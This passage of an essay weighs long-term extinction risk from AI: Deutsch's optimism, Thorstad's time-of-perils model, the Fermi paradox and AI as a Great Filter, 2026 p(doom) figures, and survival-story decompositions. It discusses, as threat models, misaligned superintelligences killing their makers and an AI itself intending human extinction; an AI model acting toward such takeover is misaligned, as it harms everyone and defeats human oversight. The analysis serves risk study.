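A civilisation that lasts for millions of years will meet dangers that nobody foresaw. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that it could in principle overcome all of them, because anything the laws of physics allow can be achieved with the right knowledge, and people can create knowledge without limit. He holds that new problems will always arise but that every one can be solved. Berry (2011), reviewing the book, describes this optimism as confidence in people's inventiveness rather than a belief that all is well. Deutsch counts any mind that can create explanations as a person, so his argument applies to both hopes.

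In the chapter that sets out *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". When people fail, he writes, it is always because they did not know enough "in time". Deutsch concedes a lot with "in time", because a possible defence can still come too late if someone can discover a deadly weapon in one year and the defence takes ten. People also learn largely from mistakes, and nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone. The New York Review of Books, in its review, suggests that the size of the universe could help, because groups that move far enough away can try risky experiments without endangering those at home.

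Nielsen (2024), who worries about "recipes for ruin", is more cautious. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, he points out that whether a discovery is ruinous can depend on what people developed before it. Long-range missiles, for instance, are less dangerous to a country that already has an effective missile shield. But some recipes may be "dominant", meaning extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances, and the only protection might be to suppress the research that leads to them. He expects someone to find a recipe for ruin eventually if discovery continues under present institutions.

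Nielsen draws some hope from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann thought the dangers of progress had no cure and could only be managed through a long series of small, correct decisions, which would take patience, flexibility and intelligence. Nielsen agrees that people have coped surprisingly well so far, and says he would probably leave the problem to later generations if superintelligence were not approaching. His view seems sounder than Deutsch's as a guide to survival, because he takes the time limit seriously. But it would still require people to keep making the right decisions forever, which is demanding.

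### Does the danger pass?

If the risk of extinction stays the same every year, the expected future is

1 ÷ (risk per year)

years. A risk of 0.1 percent a year gives 1,000 years. To expect a million years, people would need a risk of one in a million a year. As with repeated rewrites, a long future requires the risk to fall and stay low.

Sagan thought it might. He described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to use that power safely. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the idea in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose that the risk is r per century for N centuries and s per century after that. In his model, the expected future, in centuries, is

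[1 − (1 − r)^N] × (1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − s)/s

Thorstad sets r at 20 percent, in line with some of the more pessimistic estimates. His formula then gives these expected futures:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% per century | Later risk 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 65 centuries | 641 centuries | 6,401 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 14 centuries | 111 centuries | 1,077 centuries |
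| 50 centuries | 4 centuries | 4 centuries | 4 centuries |

The dangerous period therefore has to be short. If it lasted 50 such centuries, the chance of surviving it would be about 1 in 70,000, so it would hardly matter how safe life was afterwards.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk are weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, but he says people who argue this rarely explain how, or why the effect would be large enough. For example, several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's people. A world government would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as any of those countries' governments, and so at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. A long future requires risk to fall by a much larger factor.

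Another reason is that richer societies spend more on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which this drives the risk of extinction towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, as it is for climate change, whereas the worst risks probably come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend their money as well as possible.

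Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger. This is a large omission here, because an institution like the one Forethought describes could prevent wars, dangerous research and hostile AIs for a very long time. Superintelligence might therefore bring either extinction or lasting safety, depending mostly on whether its goals are right.

Expected values can also make the future look longer than it probably is. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, with a 10 percent chance that it falls to 0.01 percent after two centuries and a 90 percent chance that it stays the same. The expected future is then about 640 centuries long, but humanity is more likely than not to be extinct within four.

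### Would spreading out make life safer?

Many people expect the danger to fall once life has spread beyond the Earth, because an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption would be very unlikely to hit two planets at once. But Ord puts such natural risks at only about 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risks of all kinds. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Other star systems would be safer because of their distance, but settling them would take many thousands of years. Even for Mars, *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that a colony would need at least a century before it could feed a million people.

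*Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that most settlements could die without ending humanity. Some groups would leave Earth to be left alone and might refuse all messages from outside, in which case a hostile AI could not enter their settlement as a signal. One commenter answered that the AI could send a weapon instead, which would be much easier than sending colonists. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. The commenter also thought that any motive for hunting down isolated people on Earth would probably apply to those on Pluto. Settlement within the solar system therefore seems a good defence against a plague or a nuclear war, but a poor one against a determined superintelligence.

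Spreading out could even add to the danger. Phil Torres argues that distant civilisations could neither trust nor govern one another and would end up in catastrophic wars. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) compares this argument with Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls Torres's argument largely flawed and says the greater worry is that such arguments will delay or prevent settlement. Distance also makes war difficult, and groups that hardly interact have little to fight over.

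More settlements protect life from local disasters, but Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that, even without a war, they also increase the risk of a disaster that might destroy a whole galaxy. One candidate is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If such a disaster is possible, each new settlement is another place where someone could start it. For example, if each of 1,000 settlements has a one in a million chance of doing so per century, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per century.

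Lukas, a commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects very capable AIs to exist long before people settle other stars, with plenty of time to find a solution if their goals are right. Another commenter suggests that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could permanently reduce the risk of extinction to zero, because no disaster could catch them all. The expansion of the universe would eventually carry some groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. This is a strong reply for life that has already spread that far, but spreading out can't protect anyone in the centuries before the first probes leave.

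### Why is the sky silent?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues about alien civilisations, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. Its disc is about 10 billion years old, and *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) puts the time needed to spread through it at 1 to 100 million years. If civilisations were common and usually lasted, we might expect one to have arrived by now, or at least to have changed some stars in a way astronomers could see. Astronomers have found no sign of one.

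The *Great Filter* is whatever step makes it so rare for dead matter to become a civilisation visible across space. Humanity has already passed this step if it comes early, as the origin of life does, but it may still be ahead if it comes late.

*Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposes that AI is the late step. Garrett expects AI to advance much faster than space travel in every civilisation, because improving software is easier than keeping people alive on other planets. A civilisation would therefore face superintelligence while it still lived on one planet. It might destroy itself with AI weapons, or the superintelligence might release a deadly virus.

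Garrett checks this against the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any time. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that pass each later step, and then by L, the number of years for which a civilisation goes on transmitting. Garrett puts the astronomical terms at about 0.1 and, on optimistic assumptions, the terms for life, intelligence and technology at another 0.1. This gives

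number of civilisations = 0.01 × L

If AI ends civilisations after 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at a time, which fits the silence. But this estimate depends on the optimistic assumptions. If the terms for life, intelligence and technology were together a million times smaller, as some biologists would find plausible, there would be only about 0.01 civilisations at a time even if they transmitted for a million years, and the sky would be silent even if AI did not end them.

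### Would a surviving AI spread?

The main problem with Garrett's proposal is that an AI that killed its makers would still exist. Garrett says a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel. At 1 percent of the speed of light, its probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, and a paperclip maximizer would have a strong reason to send them. So AI can explain the silence only if it usually fails too, before it spreads. It might lose a war with other AIs, wirehead and go quiet, or halt because of some other fault.

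It would also have to fail very reliably. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes two conditions from Bostrom for a technology to be the Great Filter: nearly every advanced civilisation must discover it, and the discovery must nearly always lead to disaster. Suppose one star in a billion has produced a civilisation, which makes 250 in the Milky Way. If each had a 99 percent chance of failing before it spread, the chance that all 250 failed would be about 8 percent.

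Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation makes the condition much stricter. They estimate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies. If each of those galaxies had 250 civilisations early enough to launch such probes, fewer than about one in a billion could have done so. The failure would also have to happen early, because the first launches might come only a few decades after the dangerous technology.

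An AI might survive without spreading. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses Popov's proposal that rational AIs would not share the desire for prestige that makes people want to expand. The paper accepts this account of people's motives but argues that an AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge would still have a good reason to send out at least a few quiet probes. Like any explanation that relies on motives, Popov's has to hold for almost every AI, whatever its goals.

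*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that civilisations die out because their populations shrink, and that their machines don't carry on because machines never become conscious. That does not explain much, because a working probe could copy itself without being conscious.

The silence is therefore poor evidence that AI kills its makers. If civilisations are common, it is better evidence that AIs rarely last and spread, which would be a reason to take wireheading, halting and the other late failures more seriously. But an AI that failed in one of these ways could still have killed its makers first.

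### Rare life and loud aliens

We may be the only intelligent life. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox disappears once we account for how little anyone knows. Suppose it is equally likely that life starts on one suitable planet in ten or on one in 10^30. The average number of inhabited planets is then enormous, but there is still about a 50 percent chance that ours is the only one. People miss this possibility when they put a single best guess into each part of the Drake equation. When Sandberg and his colleagues include it, they find it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe.

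They conclude that the silence gives no good reason to be pessimistic about humanity's survival. This is nearly right. Suppose you think the chance that some late disaster destroys virtually every civilisation is 10 percent, whether life is rare or common. The sky would be silent if life is rare or if the disaster exists, but not otherwise.

| Chance that life is rare, before looking at the sky | Chance of the late disaster, after finding the sky silent |
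|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 1% | 92% |

The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is alarming only to someone who was already almost sure that life is common, and nobody has good grounds for being that sure. For everyone else, it is a reason to be slightly more pessimistic about whether intelligent life will last and spread.

Robin Hanson and his colleagues start from a different puzzle, why humanity has appeared so early when many stars will shine for trillions of years. They answer in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) that later civilisations may have no empty space in which to appear. "Loud" aliens expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control. In the model, each loud civilisation starts at a random place and time, spreads in all directions and stops when it meets another. Together they fill the universe, so any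 civilisation that finds it empty must have arisen early.

Fast expansion gives little warning, so the model is consistent with a silent sky even if loud aliens are already on their way. If a civilisation a billion light years away expands at 90 percent of the speed of light, the first light from it reaches us only about 110 million years before its probes do (ignoring the expansion of the universe). Forethought also sees loud aliens as the main threat to an institution built to last for trillions of years.

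If Hanson and his colleagues are right, some intelligent life lasts and spreads, though most civilisations may not. They assume that loud civilisations develop from quiet ones such as ours. The less likely a quiet civilisation is to become loud, the more quiet ones there must be for each loud one. If the chance were one in a thousand, intelligence would still fill the universe, but 999 of every thousand civilisations would die out or remain where they began.

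## How much should these failures change an estimate of extinction risk?

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is little help in estimating the risk to one particular civilisation, so people who want a figure for AI usually ask experts or forecasters. Insiders call this figure "p(doom)", the probability of doom, but they define doom differently. Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The period covered also varies, from a few years to a few thousand.

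### The figures of 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he thought this was ">10% within the next decade", a period that ends in 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post but then describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) uses the same date. The date may come from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). If the yearly risk were constant, 10 percent over ten years would be only about 4 percent by the end of 2030.

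*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a statement Paul Christiano made that month, in which he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quote includes no probability, and people could survive a loss of control, so it supports Hubinger's figure less than the headline suggests.

Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026) reports that Nate Soares puts the chance that AI destroys humanity in the next ten years above 50 percent and has stopped saving for retirement. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". Reports of the same person's view can differ. Scribner gives the estimate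 of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as 10 to 25 percent for a "catastrophic outcome", while the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives it as 25 percent for human extinction within a few decades.

The institute publishes its own forecasts from a panel of experts and from four leading AI models, taking the median of the models' forecasts. Both sets of forecasts cover a catastrophe caused by AI, defined for the models as one that kills at least a tenth of the world's people.

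| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | AI destroys humanity | Over 50% in ten years |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Over 10% in ten years |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | A similar catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than seven billion people alive, so the figures in the last two rows would be even lower if the question were about extinction. Hubinger therefore gives a much worse event at least five times the probability that the panel gives this catastrophe, over less than half the time. The models' answers for 2050 range from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. Assuming fairly rapid AI progress over the next six months typically raised a model's figure for 2030 by about 40 percent.

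In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) judged a lesser but still major harmful event driven by AI more likely than not by 2050. Estimates are much higher when the outcome is defined more loosely than extinction. Scribner reproduces a study by MIT and the University of Queensland in which experts gave a 21.5 percent chance of "catastrophic harm" between 2025 and 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone.

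Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour such a policy without expecting extinction.

### Surveys from before 2025

Older surveys are mostly useful as history, because the people who answered had not seen the systems of 2025 and 2026. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar describes how they deliberated in four stages. According to Shendruk, the general experts on existential risk were the most worried group. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 4.75 percent, and individual answers in nearly every group ranged from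 0 to about 75 percent.

Another survey, in 2023, asked AI researchers how likely extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, was within 100 years. The average answer was about 14 percent, according to PrivacyTools' *P(doom)*.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI to look for the source of their disagreement. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. For bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Much of their disagreement was apparently about the timing and severity of the harm, more than about whether AI would do serious harm.

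*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. It was published in March 2026, but the team collected the answers in the summer of 2024 (Tech Brew, 2025). In the survey, 54 percent thought AI had more benefits than risks and 9 percent thought the reverse. The team also asked what worried them most about AI, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports few signs of existential worry in the replies. This is fair evidence that extinction was not most researchers' main worry. It doesn't show what probability they would have given, because someone who put extinction at 5 percent might still worry most about misinformation.

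### Do the numbers rest on anything?

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Weather forecasters have physics and long records, and aviation has a century of crashes to learn from, but nobody has a record of extinctions caused by AI. Shendruk thinks averaging such guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, say forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches about extinction risk better than anyone else's.

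Some people who estimate the risk also doubt such estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the risk at 10 to 20 percent in August 2026, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such things is "really just making a wild guess". Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes once AI systems design better AI systems.

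The usual way to test forecasters is to define an event exactly, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the event is everyone's death. Harford's partial answer is that forecasters can also predict smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, which people can check. A forecaster who keeps getting these wrong deserves less trust about extinction.

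AI forecasters have a respectable record. One model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark in July 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the next task is to learn how quickly that success fades as questions become less ordinary. Extinction is about as unusual as a forecasting question can be, so the record is only mildly reassuring.

A better reply is that people have to act on some view of the odds even if they refuse to state it, and they need at least a rough number to compare a risk with a threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally make countermeasures compulsory. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of security practitioners in which 61 percent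 thought the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was already at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

The critics are right that the difference between 3 and 6 percent means very little here, but a lack of data justifies a wide range, not an estimate near zero. Harford's other complaint seems more useful. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but never asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or laptops. A single figure for extinction risk has the same fault, since it doesn't show which failures contribute to it.

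### Multiplying the chances that each escape fails

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, split the question up by listing the ways in which humanity could survive. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also helped to write the comparison of AI with a falling rock climber.) They describe four:

1. *Technical plateau*: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity.
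2. *Cultural plateau*: people ban the research that would make AI that powerful.
3. *Alignment*: AI becomes that powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
4. *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them.

Doom happens only if all four fail, so

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails) × P(3 fails) × P(4 fails)

where each probability assumes that the earlier escapes have already failed. It is like tossing up to four weighted coins and dying only if every one lands tails. The paper works out the result for several imaginary people:

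| Person | Chance that each escape works, in order | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold on each escape, and the pessimist's chance of doom comes out 6,561 times as high. Even one hesitant person can get a wide range. Someone who gives each escape between 5 and 25 percent ends up with a chance of doom between 32 and 81 percent. (The paper puts the lower end at about 24 percent, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

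Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of doom is at least 5 percent. Their simplest argument is that giving the two plateaus a combined 80 percent chance still leaves a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the chance of doom under 5 percent, someone would then have to believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75 percent chance of working. These figures are not comparable with Hubinger's, because "doom" here includes near-extinction and a loss of all meaningful choice, and the period is a few thousand years.

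Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, replies that the survival method will overestimate the danger if it misses a way to survive. One that it might miss is a world with many misaligned superintelligences, each of which stops the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a kind of oversight, but Dung says it affects the estimate only if people have it in mind when they choose the number. The traditional method lists ways for humanity to die and adds up their chances, so it underestimates the danger if the list is incomplete. Dung therefore treats the survival method's estimate as an upper bound and the traditional method's as a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong.

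This is good advice, but neither bound is firm. Someone who listed every possible escape and greatly overrated oversight would still get an estimate that was too low.

The average risk is the figure that matters to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, even if the true risk is probably lower. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when people multiply probabilities that might be wrong by factors of ten or more. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and Bates thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. But suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 60 percent. The risk is then probably 1 percent, yet it averages 6.9 percent.

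In a preprint of their paper, Cappelen and colleagues also consider whether humanity might survive through "incredible good luck", in which powerful AIs "happen to go wrong" every time they try to destroy it. They give this little weight because the luck would have to hold again and again. If each attempt had a 90 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that 20 in a row would do so is only 12 percent. Giving it little weight seems right if the failures are accidents, but it would be wrong if they came from a fault that every sufficiently intelligent machine shared, such as the inertness that Menezes predicts, because survival would then not depend on repeated luck.

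### An illustrative sum

A short calculation shows how much such faults could matter. The inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence.

- m is the chance that the system is misaligned.
- f is the chance that a misaligned system breaks down harmlessly before it can do lasting damage.
- d is the chance that everyone dies if a misaligned system does not break down.
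- g is the chance that an aligned system later fails in a way that kills everyone.

The total is

risk of extinction = m(1 − f)d + (1 − m)g

With m at 30 percent and d at 50 percent, it comes out like this:

| f | g | From a misaligned system | From an aligned system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15% | 0 | 15% |
| 30% | 0 | 10.5% | 0 | 10.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 10.5% | 7% | 17.5% |

The same kind of failure can therefore lower the total or raise it. A tendency to lose one's goals while rewriting oneself, for instance, could ruin a hostile machine's plans early on, and could turn a benevolent machine into a hostile one centuries later. The two effects cancel when

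g = mfd ÷ (1 − m)

which is about 6.4 percent when f is 30 percent. The balance point moves a great deal with m. If the chance of misalignment is only 10 percent, a g of 1.7 percent is enough to cancel the benefit, and if it is 60 percent, g has to reach 22.5 percent. People who are confident about alignment thus have more reason than pessimists to care about late failures.

How much these failures should change a published estimate depends on the period it covers. Early breakdowns could save people within Hubinger's ten years, but most late failures require a world that depends on an aligned superintelligence, and that dependence would probably take longer to develop. So over a decade these failures mostly lower the risk, from 10 percent to 9 percent if f is a tenth and to 7 percent if it is three-tenths. These reductions are upper limits, because a forecaster may already have allowed for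 machines that break.

A large f is hard to justify at present, because the argument that designed minds go quiet has a serious gap and the evidence on whether more capable systems become less coherent is mixed. A large g is also hard to justify, since a halt would probably leave survivors. But even a small yearly chance of a lethal failure could make g the larger term over thousands of years.

### What the sum leaves out

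Some early breakdowns would be harmful. If a tenth of them killed everyone, the total in the second row of the table would rise from 10.5 to 11.4 percent. Early breakdowns would still reduce the risk of extinction unless a broken machine were as likely to kill everyone as a working one.

Repairs matter more, because the sum counts a harmless breakdown as final, and the makers would probably try again. If they fixed the fault without changing the system's goal, the risk would return to 15 percent. If they instead built a new system each time, with the same odds, until one worked, the total risk would be about 11.5 percent, because some of the later systems would be aligned.

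The calculation also multiplies averages, which gives the wrong answer when two inputs share a cause. Suppose developers are equally likely to be rushed or careful. If they are rushed, m is 50 percent and d is 80 percent, because they check the goal badly and also give the machine too much power. If they are careful, m is 10 percent and d is 20 percent. The averages are still 30 and 50 percent, but with no breakdowns the risk is 21 percent instead of 15.

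A common cause behind f and g can also change how the estimate should respond to a breakdown. Perhaps superintelligences are all sturdy, with f and g both zero, or all fragile, with f at 60 percent and g at 20 percent. If the two cases are equally likely, the total is still 17.5 percent, as in the last row of the table. But a single harmless breakdown would then prove that such minds are fragile, and the estimate should rise to 20 percent, though people would be tempted to lower it.

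There are also failures nobody has thought of. Statisticians can use a record of past failures to estimate roughly how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The chance is about equal to the share of past failures that were the only one of their kind. If 12 out of 100 recorded accidents were each the only one of their kind, the next accident would have about a 12% chance of being of a new kind. I. J. Good, who later described the ultraintelligent machine, published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. However, the method assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and there are no past cases involving a superintelligence, which would be the second barrel in Yudkowsky's analogy.

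Unknown failures could raise f as easily as g, so they do not obviously push the estimate in either direction, but they do make extreme estimates hard to defend. The strong optimist puts the risk at 1 in 10,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that the optimist's reasoning has missed something important, and the risk in that case is 10 percent, the total risk is about 0.5 percent, or 50 times the original figure. The same correction lowers very high estimates. Scribner reports that Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99 percent. If there is a 5 percent chance that he has overlooked something that would halve the risk, the figure falls to about 97.5 percent, which makes survival 250 times as likely.

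### Is a long list of failures evidence of danger?

The chance that at least one of these failures happens depends on how likely each one is, as well as on how many there are. Twenty independent failures with a 1 percent chance each give an 18 percent chance of at least one, but if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the total is 0.2 percent. Reading about wireheading, hostile simulators, corrupted goals and warring copies in quick succession may make one of them feel inevitable even if the total is small. A commenter on an essay by Hanania, a writer who doubts that AI will cause doom, gives the example of being killed by a random brick, which is very unlikely even though there may be infinitely many ways for it to happen.

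The length of a list of failures also depends on how its writer divides them. "The machine loses its goal" can be one entry, or three if bugs, drift and damaged backups are listed separately, but the danger is the same. Many entries also share a cause, so their probabilities do not simply add.

Sceptics can make the same kind of calculation. As the commenter explains it, Hanania argues that several largely independent arguments would each rule out doom, so doom is possible only if all of them are wrong. If ten independent arguments each had a 20 percent chance of being right, the chance that all were wrong would be only 11 percent. An eleventh would lower the figure further, but it would be easy to think of one, and arguments overlap as much as failures do.

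A list of failures is evidence of danger only if it would probably have been shorter in a safer world. A list of imagined failures probably wouldn't have been, because clever people who set out to find twenty ways for a machine to go wrong would very likely find twenty even if the machine were safe. A list of failures that engineers have seen is better evidence, because its length depends on how the machines behave as well as on how hard people look.

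A list can still correct the mistake of feeling safe because no path to disaster comes to mind. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who ask "But how?", and they present its scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid. They sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans by who intends it: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. These categories cover every case by definition, so humanity survives only if it avoids all five, but this leaves open how likely each one is. An optimist who is confident that the total risk is below 1 percent has to believe that the five average about 0.2 percent each, and should be able to give a reason for every one.
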